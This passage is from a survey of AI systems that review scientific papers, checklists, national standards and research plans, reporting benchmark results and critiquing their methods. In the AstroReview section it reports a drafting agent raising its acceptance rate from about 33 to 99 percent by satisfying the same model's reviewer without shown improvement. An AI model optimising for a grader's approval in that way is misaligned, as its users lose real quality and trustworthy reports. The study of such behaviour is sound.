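The main measure is false support, the share of Flawed or Questioned claims that a system labels Supported. Such a label is probably the most harmful kind of mistake, because a reader who sees an Unverified label at least knows that the question is open. The table shows how the systems labeled the 3,050 claims with a known problem. Codex and Claude Code are general-purpose coding agents, and Codex used the same model as FactReview, GPT-5.5.

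| System | Problem detected | Left Unverified | Labelled Supported (false support) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactReview | 2,330 (76.4%) | 513 (16.8%) | 207 (6.8%) |
| Codex | 2,153 (70.6%) | 429 (14.1%) | 468 (15.3%) |
| Claude Code | 2,101 (68.9%) | 438 (14.4%) | 511 (16.8%) |

FactReview accepted 261 fewer problematic claims than Codex. It detected 177 more of them and left 84 more Unverified, so about two thirds of the improvement came from detecting problems.

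A system could bring false support down to zero by labeling every claim Unverified, so the evaluation also measures coverage, the share of sound claims that a system labels Supported. FactReview's coverage was 77.6 percent, lower than Codex's 81.7 percent. With a looser rule that requires only one sufficient check, FactReview reached 84.7 percent coverage and 10.4 percent false support, both better than Codex's results.

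A sound claim without the Supported label may only be Unverified, so low coverage does not necessarily mean a high false-alarm rate. A smaller study gives some evidence on precision. Graduate students judged problems that FactReview had reported and human reviewers had not. After checking the evidence, they accepted 84.6 percent of FactReview's judgements, compared with 72.9 percent of Codex's.

The researchers then removed or replaced parts of the system.

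| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| No literature checks | Share of problems detected falls by 14.6 points |
| No check of experimental design | False support rises from 6.8 to 12.7 percent, and coverage from 77.6 to 80.2 percent |
| A model assigns the status instead of a program | False support rises from 6.8 to 12.4 percent, coverage rises from 77.6 to 80.9 percent, and problems detected fall from 76.4 to 71.3 percent |
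| No execution of code (28 papers with code) | False support rises from 6.5 to 8.0 percent, and coverage falls from 80.0 to 76.8 percent |

Removing the literature checks lowered detection more than removing any other branch. Removing the design check nearly doubled false support, perhaps because a claim can agree with the reported numbers even when the experiment could not have established it.

The third row is the most useful for designing a panel. The model had the same claims and evidence as the program, along with the complete rules, yet it accepted about 170 more problematic claims. Yue and colleagues also applied the two-thirds rule to the model's output, so miscounting the checks probably doesn't explain the difference. More likely, the model overlooked contradictions or treated evidence for part of a claim as evidence for all of it.

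CiteAudit's precision collapsed when ordinary code replaced its judge model. This doesn't contradict the point above, because that code had to decide whether two untidy strings of text referred to the same paper, which requires interpretation. In FactReview, models have already interpreted the evidence, and the program only combines their answers. CiteTracer divides the work similarly, using code to compare fields that it can standardise and models for the remaining differences.

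The 300 papers used to test FactReview include 52 AI-generated ones from the Agents4Science 2025 conference. FactReview detected 79.9 percent of the problems in these papers, compared with 69.3 percent in accepted papers from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Its false support was also higher, at 8.4 percent against 4.4 percent. Both rates rose because it left far fewer problematic claims Unverified in the AI-generated papers (12 percent against 26 percent). An AI reviewer can therefore find most of the known problems in AI-written papers, but Codex, the general-purpose agent, gave false support to 18.9 percent of them.

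### Running the code

One paper in the test describes a system that generates 3D city scenes from written instructions. FactReview ran the system twice on the same scene, once with the instruction "university campus" and once with "industrial district". Both runs produced images, but the descriptions that reached the image renderer were identical. FactReview and Codex both labelled the claim of text control "Questioned", while a single model call labelled it "Supported".

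FactReview also reran the paper's measurement of image quality, on which lower scores are better. It got 392 and 390, while the paper reports 369. FactReview labeled the result Questioned instead of Flawed, because a numerical gap alone doesn't prove an error when nobody knows how much the result normally varies. Another fault can be found without running any code. The paper credits one component with the largest improvement, but its own results show that removing a different component hurts performance more than three times as much.

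Such evidence is hard to get. Only 28 of the 300 papers had code, and many of those runs failed.

| Stage reached | Papers |
|---|---|
| Code available | 28 |
| Required resources available and software set up | 19 |
| At least one experiment finished | 14 |
| The relevant number recovered | 11 |
| Result usable as evidence for or against a claim | 8 |

FactReview may repair a failed run up to three times. It can change software versions, file paths and launch settings but not the scientific code, because then it would be testing its own program instead of the authors'. Repairs raised the number of usable experiments from 24 to 36 of the 56 planned. A review cost $3.20 in model calls on average, and the total was $14.40 for papers on which at least one experiment finished. Few papers had usable results, so the small effect of execution in the table of changes is weak evidence of how much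 running code would help if authors routinely supplied working versions.

### Two agents on a textbook

*Automated Textbook Auditing with Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, by Cristescu, Dumitran and colleagues, describes a smaller project that checks school textbooks, presumably written by people. A factual agent and a technical agent review each section of a chapter in parallel. The factual agent can search the web for history and other humanities subjects. For technical subjects, both agents rely on knowledge from the model's training. A judge model then removes findings it classifies as false alarms.

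The technical agent reported 56 errors in a 283-page Romanian computer-science textbook. An expert judged 35 correct (62.5 percent), 13 debatable and 8 wrong. All 18 reports of invalid code syntax were correct, but only 8 of the 18 reported contradictions were. Code syntax follows fixed rules, but a passage that looks contradictory can be consistent under a convention the agent didn't apply.

In a history and social sciences textbook, the factual agent and others reported five factual errors, including garbled names of the Nobel laureates Banting and Macleod. No expert checked these results. Cristescu and colleagues report the technical agent's findings for one book and the factual agent's for the other, so the pilots don't show what running both agents on the same chapter adds. They also did not measure recall, and the human reviewer never sees findings that the judge model rejects.

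### When the evidence is missing

Even a system that searches well can fail to get the evidence it needs. DeepSciVerify found the abstracts of 94.9 percent of 412 cited papers but the full text of only 80.8 percent. When the full text is unavailable and the abstract doesn't contain enough evidence to judge a claim, the claim remains unresolved. Ansorge suggests that publishers run the checks themselves, since they can more easily get access to each other's articles. Without code and data, a reviewer can check whether a paper's claims match its tables but not whether the tables are right.

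Even human checkers often lack the evidence to verify a claim. In the 60 papers with complete lists, FactReview's annotators left 1,900 of 7,300 claims (26 percent) Unverified. A reviewer that must label every claim right or wrong will wrongly reject or wrongly support many such claims. The final report should therefore list unverified claims separately and state what was missing, so that an editor can ask for the article, the script or the data.

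Ansorge also proposes that authors submit a short justification for every citation, although he expects some authors to have AI write generic ones. An AI system that writes a paper could provide evidence that is easier to check by saving the exact passage that supports each citation, and the script and output behind each number, while it still has them open. A verifier agent would then have less to search for, but it would still need to confirm that the saved passages and outputs are genuine.

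## Clinical manuscripts and national standards: checking compliance with written rules

A compliance reviewer checks a document against a rulebook item by item and reports each item the document fails to satisfy. The rulebook is usually public and short enough to fit in a prompt, unlike the articles and code a fact checker needs. The best-known examples are the reporting guidelines of medical journals, which list what a paper must report. *The Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE) Statement* has 22 items. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 for studies of diagnostic tests, and *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) lists 27 for systematic reviews, which collect and combine the studies on one question.

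Software can check some of these items by searching the text or adding up numbers, but others need a reader to judge whether a description is good enough.

| Guideline | An item that code can largely settle | An item that needs reading |
|---|---|---|
| STROBE | Is there a statement about funding? | Does the paper explain how it dealt with participants who dropped out? |
| STARD | Is there a registration number? | Is the test described in enough detail for someone to repeat it? |
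| PRISMA | Does the title identify the paper as a systematic review? | Does the paper define every outcome for which it sought data? |

A study that complies fully can still be unsound, since an author can describe a bad method completely. Page and colleagues warn against using their checklist to judge how well a review was conducted.

### How well models tick off a checklist

*Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (Kataoka, So and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten models, all now old, could judge if published medical reviews reported each item on the PRISMA checklist. People presumably wrote the reviews, and two human assessors had already judged every item independently and settled their disagreements. On ten reviews, the models' average accuracy was about 79 percent when the prompt included the checklist and 45 percent when it didn't. An AI reviewer therefore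 needs to be given the written rules, even well-known ones that it has probably seen in training.

An editor mostly wants to find omissions, so the table gives the share of missing items a model caught and the share of reported items it wrongly called missing.

| Model | Reviews | Missing items caught | Reported items called missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10 | 85.7% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 120 | 49.3% | 4.9% |
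| GPT-4o | 10 | 33.9% | 2.7% |

Kataoka and colleagues define sensitivity as the share of reported items that a model recognises and suggest high-sensitivity models such as GPT-4o for first screening. That advice is backwards for finding omissions, because GPT-4o missed two thirds of them.

Some omissions were much harder for Qwen3-Max to catch than others. The assessors found no rating of how certain the evidence was in 77 reviews, and the model wrongly passed only 2 of these on that item. They found no adequate description of the methods used to tabulate or display results in 92 reviews, and the model passed all 92. Almost every review contains tables, and the model probably mistook them for a description of the method. On 14 items, it caught no omissions. It also made mistakes on items that need little judgement. The assessors failed 14 titles for not identifying the paper as a systematic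 review, and the model passed 13 of them, although a simple word search might have caught most of these omissions.

People also disagree about what counts as adequate. *Agreement between large language models, human reviewers, and authors* (Bilgin, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) compared how two models, five human reviewers and the original authors assessed 17 rheumatology papers. All of them agreed on whether a paper stated its objectives and limitations. But Gemini 3 Pro and the senior reviewer agreed less often than chance would predict on whether a paper explained how it dealt with dropouts. The prompt told the models not to infer anything unstated, whereas an experienced reader can often work out the answer from a flowchart. The study had no answer key, so it can't show who was right.

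Compliance scores also vary between models. Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026), in *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, gave three models the same 20 randomised trials and the CONSORT guideline. The models' average compliance scores were 81, 64 and 55 percent. With a pass mark of 90 percent, ChatGPT-4o would have passed five trials and the other two models none. The models agreed almost completely on background and objectives and differed most on whether a paper explained why the trial had ended. Nobody scored the trials by hand, so it is unclear which model was most accurate.

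### Gates that stop a draft

These results are a good reason to let code settle every item it can. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (Nam, Jeong and Kim, 2026) describes MedSci Skills, a clinical-writing system built on that principle. The system has 43 modules for steps such as analysing data, drafting text and checking references. Nam and colleagues tested it on three short manuscripts that Claude, an AI model, had written from public datasets.

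The modules pass files to one another, and a set of checks called a gate tests the files between steps. If a check fails, the system stops and identifies the line or value that caused the failure. Without the gate, every later step would use the error as if it were correct. Ordinary software runs 21 of the checks.

| Family | Coded checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 5 | Does the author list match the record in a bibliographic database? |
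| Numbers | 6 | Do the exclusions add up to the number of patients analysed? |
| Scope and confounding | 3 | Does a survey at a single point in time lead to a conclusion about prognosis? |
| Reporting guidelines | 3 | If the paper names the AI extension of a guideline, does it also name the original? |
| Style and process | 4 | Does the analysis script fix its random seed? |

A person or a separate model judges questions such as whether the limitations section is candid. In one manuscript on obesity and diabetes, a coded check found prognostic wording in the conclusion, although the study was a one-time survey. The manuscript passed after a rewrite limited the conclusion to an association.

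A check that can halt the process needs a very low false-alarm rate. If each of 21 checks wrongly failed 2 percent of clean drafts, independently of the others, together they would stop 35 percent of clean drafts. Nam and colleagues therefore let a coded check flag a problem only where the check needs no interpretation.

Code can't fully check even numerical claims. A script compared 136 of them in the three manuscripts with the saved analysis tables. It found exact matches for 74 (54 percent), partial matches such as rounded figures for 48, and no match for 14. Someone still has to decide whether a rounded or derived figure fairly restates the result.

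### The 27 planted defects

To test the coded checks, Nam and colleagues planted one defect at a time in a copy of a manuscript or its files and ran the check designed to find it. For comparison, they gave a model from the family that had written the manuscripts one attempt at each defect, using a single general prompt that asked it to list every problem it could find.

| Kind of defect | Planted | Found by coded checks | Found by the model |
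|---|---|---|---|
| Style conventions | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Naming of the reporting guideline | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Analysis code | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Citations | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Patient counts and other numbers | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Conclusion too broad for the design | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Promised analysis missing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 27 | 27 | 11 |

The coded checks found every planted defect and raised no false alarms on the clean copies, while the model found 41 percent of the defects. But the builders had written the checks for faults that kept recurring in their own earlier projects, and then planted faults of the same kinds. The perfect score shows that the software does what they intended but, as Nam and colleagues acknowledge, not how many errors it would catch in manuscripts with faults that nobody anticipated.

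The test also did not cover whether a manuscript described its methods adequately, because all six guideline defects concerned the guideline's name. The team did not run the two defects that needed a live database search, which were an invented reference and a wrong author list.

The false-alarm result is just as narrow, because it counts only the signal that each planted defect should trigger. Even if 27 unrelated clean documents had produced no false alarms, the true rate could still be about 10 percent. Outside the test, the checks did raise false alarms. One wrongly reported a missing adjustment for a confounder, because the table was arranged differently from those the check was designed to read. Another flagged the team's own paper for prognostic claims that it only discusses as an example.

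The comparison put the model at a disadvantage because it lacked the bibliography file, the analysis scripts and the style rules, which include a limit on em dashes. It found 9 of the 11 defects that were visible in the text and did not involve style or code. A fairer test would give the model every file and the written rules, count its false alarms, and use defects chosen by someone else. Nam, who founded the company that releases the toolkit, and his co-authors plan a blinded study in which independent reviewers classify each flag.

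### GB/T-Reviewer and the standard for writing standards

China has more than 40,000 national standards, and one of them, GB/T 1.1, sets out how to write the others. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted 7,306 errors of 25 types in 488 standards, about 15 in each. The standards were presumably written by people. Software made the structural errors, and a language model wrote those that depend on meaning. The table shows how many of these errors GPT-5.5 found with a single prompt.

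| Dimension | Example of an error | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | An appendix has the wrong label | 72% |
| Scope | The text covers products outside the stated scope | 82% |
| Strength of wording | "Should" appears where the rule needs "shall" | 42% |
| Terminology | A technical term has no definition | 19% |
| References | The text cites a standard that is not in the reference list | 44% |

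GB/T-Reviewer, the researchers' own system, combines four kinds of reviewer. One agent reads the whole document for all 25 types of error, using the same prompt as the single reviewer. Five specialists each check one dimension, and seven other agents each look for one type of error that broader reviewers often miss. The system also has three rule scanners, and a merging step combines all the findings.

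Each scanner divides the work between software and a model differently. For references, software does nearly everything, because it can compare the standards cited in the text with the reference list. For wording, software extracts every sentence with a word such as "shall" or "should", and a model judges whether the word is right. No fixed rule can decide that, because the answer depends on whether the clause is meant as a requirement or as advice. For terminology, software indexes the defined terms and where they occur, and a model checks the index for problems. FactReview reverses the order, with models interpreting the evidence and a program deciding the status.

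### A score that barely counts false alarms

A finding counts as correct only if it names the right section, dimension and error type. This is strict, and an agent that files a real error under the wrong rule, as some did in the credit-memo experiment, gets no credit. Besides recall, Wang and colleagues report the share of documents in which a system finds at least ten errors, and a combined score called CMCS. For one document, the combined score is

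*r* × e^−(1 − *r*) × (1 − 0.15 × *F*/(*F* + 100))

where *r* is the share of planted errors found and *F* is the number of surplus flags. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to documents with more errors. The second factor penalises misses and the third penalises surplus flags, but only slightly. A system that finds 9 of 15 errors scores 0.40 with no surplus flags, 0.39 with 30 and 0.37 with 100. However many it adds, it can't lose more than 15 percent of its score.

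With GPT-5.5, GB/T-Reviewer raised recall from 51 to 73 percent and the combined score from 0.32 to 0.51. Human reviewers reached 83 percent recall and a combined score of 0.66 on a separate set of documents. The system needs at least 15 model calls per document, and Wang and colleagues did not compare it with running the single prompt 15 times.

They don't report precision either, but their figures allow a rough estimate. At 73 percent recall, the combined score without surplus flags would be at least 0.559. The reported score is 0.509, about 9 percent lower, and a penalty that large implies an average of at least 146 surplus flags per document, alongside about 11 correct ones. Some surplus flags may point to real faults in the original standards or to real errors labeled with the wrong type. The same calculation gives at least 55 surplus flags for the human reviewers, which seems high,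 so the published figures may not all come from the same documents. Still, GB/T-Reviewer's prompts allow findings of medium confidence, and a person may have to read many flags to benefit from the extra recall.

### What happens without the whole-document pass

Wang and colleagues removed one kind of reviewer at a time from the GPT-5.5 version.

| Version | Documents with at least ten errors found | Combined score |
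|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 79% | 0.51 |
| Without the seven error-type agents | about 60% | about 0.48 |
| Without the five dimension specialists | about 57% | about 0.44 |
| Without the whole-document pass | about 8% | about 0.22 |
| Single prompt only | 24% | 0.32 |

Removing the rule scanners also lowered the scores, but only removing the whole-document pass made the system worse than a single prompt, with recall falling to about 42 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that without that pass, the other agents work from fragmented evidence. However, according to the prompts they published, the specialists and the error-type agents all received the complete document, and only the scanners worked from extracts.

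Simply pooling the errors found by different parts of the system explains most of the collapse. The single prompt, which is also the whole-document pass, finds 51 percent of the errors on its own, and the rest of the system finds about 42 percent. If the two missed errors independently, together they would find 1 − 0.495 × 0.58, or about 71 percent, close to the full system's 73 percent. The threshold of ten errors makes the fall look steeper than it is, because the average number found per document drops from just above the threshold, at about 11, to about 6.

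It is harder to explain why 14 specialised model calls found less than one general prompt. The specialists' prompts begin with software-selected excerpts for the model to inspect first, so it may have searched the rest of the document less carefully. The merging step may also have dropped findings that the whole-document pass didn't confirm. Counting the specialists' findings before merging, and rerunning the specialists without the excerpts, would help separate these explanations.

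The experiment therefore doesn't measure what happens when specialists receive only fragments. The closest evidence is the low recall of 'coarse', whose agents reviewed research papers section by section. A reviewer that has only section 7 of a standard can't check whether section 3 defines a term or whether the reference list includes a cited document.

An extract can avoid part of this problem if software builds it from the complete document. The terminology index is much shorter than the standard, yet it shows which defined terms never appear in the main text. The software builds the index from the definitions, so a reviewer still has to read the full text to find terms that nobody defined.

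## Plans reviewed before they are carried out

A reviewer of a finished paper can compare its claims with its tables, but a plan has no results, and many of its faults appear only when somebody carries it out. A reviewer could read the whole plan for the study of night-shift nurses without learning that most of the nurses mute their phones before they sleep. Even a careful review of a plan is therefore partly a prediction. *rTaste* (2026), a study of experiments that AI agents propose, notes that judgements of research ideas can change after someone tries them.

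A reviewer can ask whether anyone could carry out the plan as written, whether it follows the rules, and whether it is a good plan. A study that includes 400 nurses but budgets for only 300 can't be carried out as written, and a plan with no consent procedure breaks a rule. It is much harder to judge whether nightly text messages are worth testing, and experts may disagree.

### Can anyone carry out the plan?

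Many agent teams divide a task between a planner, which writes the steps, and an executor, which carries them out with tools such as file search. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, put a verifier between the two. It receives the task, the list of available tools and the AI-written plan, and checks three things:

- **Completeness.** Does every part of the request have at least one step?
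- **Executability.** Does each step name a specific tool and give it specific inputs, without placeholders that the executor can't fill?
- **Dependencies.** Do later steps use only outputs that earlier steps produce?

If the verifier reports a defect, the planner revises the plan, at most twice, and then the executor starts work.

Jiang and colleagues prompt the verifier to approve a plan by default, to request a revision only for a specific defect that a different plan would fix, and to ignore style. They chose this rule because language models that review their own answers tend to report problems that don't exist. A paper's author can ignore a false alarm, but a planner responds by rewriting its plan and may replace a working plan with a broken one.

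They tested the verifier on MCP-Atlas, a collection of tasks that require many different tools. The table shows the share of tasks completed, with MiniMax-M2.7 as the executor throughout.

| Planner | No verifier | GLM-5.1 as verifier | GPT-5.4 as verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 69.9% | 74.5% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | 75.3% | 80.4% |

GLM-5.1's team completed 83.8 percent of the tasks when GPT-5.4 checked its plans, 14 points more than without a verifier. The best team without a verifier completed 80.4 percent, but the results without a verifier have margins of error of 2 to 3 points, so this smaller difference could be chance. The team with the verifier also cost less than that team, 3.9 cents per task instead of 4.2, because checking a short plan costs less than writing one.

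The other combinations did less well. GPT-5.4 gained nothing from checking its own plans, while the cost rose from 4.2 to 7.0 cents. When GLM-5.1 checked GPT-5.4's plans, the success rate fell by 5 points, even though the verifier approved by default. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a verifier is worth its cost only if it could write a better plan than the planner. GLM-5.1 gained a little from checking its own plans, so this is probably only a rule of thumb. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about financial documents, adding Qwen3.5-27B as a verifier raised accuracy from 53.3 to 62.7 percent. The researchers see the same pattern there, although they did not test Qwen3.5-27B as the planner in that team.

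These figures count completed tasks, so they don't measure how many of the verifier's objections were right. Without a comparison to a neutral prompt, we also can't tell how much the default-approve rule helps. The rule probably makes the verifier miss more defects. That may be acceptable when an executor can recover from a bad step, but less so for a study that will spend a year's budget.

Ordinary software can do part of this work. *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a report-writing system called Ptah, in which code first checks whether a research plan has the right format and stays within the limits on tool use. A model then judges whether the plan covers the user's question and whether its sections fit together. A plan that fails either check goes back for revision before any research starts.

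Software can check a plan completely if the plan is in a formal language that defines the conditions and effects of every action. The program starts from the initial situation, confirms that each action is possible, updates the situation, and compares the result with the goal. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compared such a program with GPT-4 checking its own answers to puzzles and formal planning problems. GPT-4's self-criticism mostly made the results worse, while the program's feedback improved them considerably. GPT-5.4's checks of its own plans on MCP-Atlas neither harmed nor improved the results.

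### Corrections that spoil a good plan

A reviewer can do more harm if it has the power to replace a plan. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, compared two rules for using the same reviewer's advice. Under broad override, the reviewer's recommendation always becomes the final decision. Under an evidence gate, the recommendation replaces the original decision only if the reviewer gives evidence that the original breaks a rule and the replacement obeys it, and software confirms that evidence against the data.

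In each of 96 tasks, an agent proposes one of seven policies. Each of seven imaginary people has an ideal policy, represented as a point in space. The chosen policy must lie within a fixed distance of one protected person's ideal. The best policy is the one within this limit that has the smallest total weighted distance to all seven ideals. Ali gave the reviewer three proposals for every task: the best policy, one that broke the limit, and one that obeyed the limit but wasn't the best.

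The reviewers were two fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. Ali also tested them on 96 tasks that involved choosing a portfolio of public projects within limits on cost and on coverage of a protected group. The table shows how broad override affected proposals that already satisfied the rules.

| Tasks | Reviewer | Best proposals replaced by worse ones (of 96) | Weaker proposals replaced by the best one (of 96) |
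|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | Qwen | 85 | 2 |
| Policies | Mistral | 85 | 6 |
| Portfolios | Qwen | 57 | 49 |
| Portfolios | Mistral | 39 | 84 |

The evidence gate only allows changes to proposals that break a rule, so it changed none of these. This preserved every correct choice but also blocked every improvement in the last column. On proposals that did break a rule, the gate reached the best option as often as broad override did, except on the portfolio tasks, where it lost two of Qwen's repairs.

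Which rule is better depends on how often the original proposal is already right. Let *s* be the share of best proposals that broad override spoils, *m* the share of weaker ones that it turns into the best, and *c* the share of rule-abiding proposals that are already the best. Broad override loses *cs* and gains (1 − *c*)*m*, so the gate leaves more best choices in place when

*c* > *m*/(*s* + *m*)

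For Mistral, the threshold is about 7 percent on the policy tasks and 68 percent on the portfolio tasks. A designer would need to measure all three shares before giving a reviewer the power to overrule.

The reviewers seem to have been better at checking a limit than at finding the best option. Only one policy met the limit in an earlier, easier version of the policy task, so a reviewer didn't have to compare total distances. In that version, broad override spoiled only 8 of 96 correct proposals with Qwen and 5 with Mistral.

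The models also wrote their own proposals for the 96 policy tasks, and a separate call to the same model reviewed them. Qwen chose the best policy in only 8 tasks. Broad override spoiled 7 of those and corrected 2 others, leaving 3 right, while the gate raised the total to 9. Mistral chose the best policy in 4 tasks. Broad override spoiled all 4 but corrected 6 others, leaving 6 right, while the gate kept the original 4. Both models usually went wrong by choosing the policy closest to the protected person's ideal, which satisfies the limit but ignores everyone else.

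The reviewers may have replaced good proposals because the form always asked for a recommendation, although they could recommend the original. Ali therefore added an explicit choice to keep the proposal, replace it or escalate the decision, and reran 48 of the policy tasks. Qwen now kept all 48 correct proposals, but it also kept all 48 weaker ones and 19 of the 48 that broke the limit. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals, three of them with policies that broke the limit. It replaced 30 of the 48 weaker proposals with the best one, and 5 others with policies that broke the limit. Neither model escalated any decisions. The same instruction can make one model too passive and fail to restrain another, so designers should test a default-approve rule on the model that will use it.

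Larger models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, and few real plans come as a table of seven options with a known best answer. An evidence gate also enforces only the rules its designer wrote down. It could stop a reviewer from replacing a sound study design on a vague suspicion, but it couldn't act on a serious flaw that no rule covers. Ali suggests, without testing the idea, that a reviewer could act alone on rule violations that software can confirm and send its other suggestions to a person or a second review.

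Even a reviewer that only comments can make a draft worse if its comments are vague. In *AstroReview*, the test of AI review for telescope proposals, an AI agent revised its drafts in response to a reviewer's comments. When the reviewer did not quote the faulty passage, the agent often changed unrelated sections and sometimes altered correct text. The researchers then required the reviewer to quote the exact passage in every criticism, which made the revisions more accurate.

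### Accepting weak telescope proposals

*AstroReview* also tested whether a reviewer could tell strong proposals from weak ones. The strong ones were human-written abstracts from successful proposals to use the Hubble Space Telescope. Observatories rarely publish the proposals they reject, so the researchers created the weak ones by using software to damage the successful abstracts. The software deleted about a third of the sentences, shuffled the rest, replaced some exact numbers and instrument names with vague words, and cut off some endings.

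Qwen-2.5-72B, by now an old model, decided whether to accept each abstract.

| Set-up | Original abstracts accepted | Damaged abstracts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 79.8% | 58.5% |
| Two reviewers and a model that combines their reports | 80.5% | 48.2% |
| The same, with a final check for errors in the review | 87.1% | 46.7% |

The full set-up was the best at recognising successful proposals but rejected fewer than half of the damaged ones. It was more lenient than the single reviewer and apparently no better at telling the two kinds apart. *d′*, a measure of discrimination that can also be calculated from Liu's credit-memo results, is 1.05 for both arrangements and 0.81 for the panel without the final check. All but one of the percentages are consistent with a sample of 272 abstracts of each kind. If that was the sample, the full set-up rejected 32 fewer damaged abstracts than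 the single reviewer, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers suggest that the damaged abstracts were hard to reject because they still described attractive targets and valuable science. A reviewer had to notice what was missing, and language models also had difficulty doing this with the clinical notes and psychology papers. But a real rejected proposal may be well written and have a less interesting aim or an unrealistic observing plan, so a reviewer good at spotting scrambled prose could be poor at finding those faults, or the reverse.

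The test also left out the two parts of *AstroReview* that could have been most useful, because the researchers had only abstracts, which don't reliably contain the necessary details. One part was designed to search the literature for similar observations. The other was designed to run the telescope's simulation software, which predicts when a target is visible and how clear the signal will be, and can reveal an execution problem before anyone uses telescope time.

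In a further experiment, the drafting agent revised proposals using the reviewer's comments, and the acceptance rate rose from about 33 to 99 percent after one revision. The same model played both roles, no astronomer judged the revised drafts, and the reviewer had already accepted about four in ten damaged abstracts. The increase shows that the drafting agent could satisfy this reviewer, but the observing plans may not have improved.

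### Which research proposal is better?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement more directly by asking models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers reading each proposal. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

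Nobody knows which proposals would have led to the best research, so this test treats a researcher's preference as the right answer. Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often each proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with 77 percent of the preferences.

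The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60 percent, and the average across all the models was 52 percent. Even the best score may be mostly luck, because if 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the highest score would on average be close to 60 percent. Fable 5's score rose from 48 to 60 percent as it used more reasoning, which is some evidence of real skill. But none of the nine later models in the test did better. Kimi K3 scored 59 percent, Claude Opus 5 scored 51 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48 percent.

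Baig and colleagues found two biases that may explain some of the models' mistakes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, and models with larger changes tended to score lower. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original research question, although they were instructed not to. In pairs written for the same question, 42 percent of their explanations relied on this, compared with 5 percent in other pairs. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs that shared one, a gain of only about three pairs.

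The human figure of 77 percent applies only to pairs on which someone had a strong opinion. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers who compared proposals written for the same question agreed only 53 percent of the time. They had 90 minutes for five questions with three proposals each, or about six minutes per proposal, followed by an hour of discussion. A commenter on the online version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

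The recorded discussions show why people disagreed:

| Reason | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, novelty and practicality | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
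| Other reasons | 19% |

More careful reading could fix the misreadings, and a literature search could fill the gaps in knowledge. An AI reviewer might help with both. Conflicting expectations are harder to settle, because often only the experiment can show who is right. When two researchers simply value different things, a model has to learn whose preferences to follow. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences in the final test, so a model whose choices differ from that researcher's loses many points even if those choices are reasonable.

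Running the proposed experiments avoids some of these problems because the results can show whether a prediction was right. In *rTaste*, each agent read a recent paper and proposed five inexpensive experiments. The researchers then compared the agents' expectations with the outcome of every experiment. The agents were worse at judging their proposals than at making them. The researchers found no evidence that the experiment an agent chose was better than the one it had written first. On average, a team of agents did not propose measurably better experiments than a single agent using the same model.

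Models do much better when they can change a plan after seeing results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model designed the experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the best human expert's score with less than half the computing time (a 2.3-fold advantage, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37). It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts.

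*TasteVal* and *TASTE* used different tasks and partly different models, so the contrast doesn't prove that feedback explains the difference in their results. In *TasteVal*, a poor plan wastes one experiment and the next can correct it, and success is a measured score instead of someone's opinion. Still, when a small trial is easy to run, it may reveal more than another reviewer would. For example, sending messages to 20 nurses for a week would show how many of them mute their phones.

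## AI research systems that check their own papers

Several AI systems that plan and run experiments now also write papers about them and review those papers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, which proposes ideas in machine learning, writes and runs the code, drafts a paper and then reviews it. The researchers submitted three of its papers to a conference workshop that accepted 70 percent of submissions. The human reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-written, but not which ones. One paper scored high enough for acceptance, and the researchers withdrew it, as they had planned to do with all three.

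### A reviewer that predicts acceptance

The AI Scientist reviews papers with its Automated Reviewer, which resembles the repeated panel in the credit-memo experiment. o4-mini, by now an old model, reviews the PDF five times under the guidelines of a large machine-learning conference. Each review contains scores, strengths, weaknesses and a recommendation to accept or reject. In a further call, the model acts as area chair, the person who oversees a paper's reviewers, by looking for a consensus among the five reviews and making the final decision.

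Lu and colleagues compared these decisions with real ones on human-written papers from the ICLR conference. Their human benchmark was a 2021 experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, in which two independent committees judged the same submissions.

| | Accepted papers it also accepted | Rejected papers it accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017 to 2024 | 83% | 45% | 69% |
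| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 | 83% | 52% | 66% |
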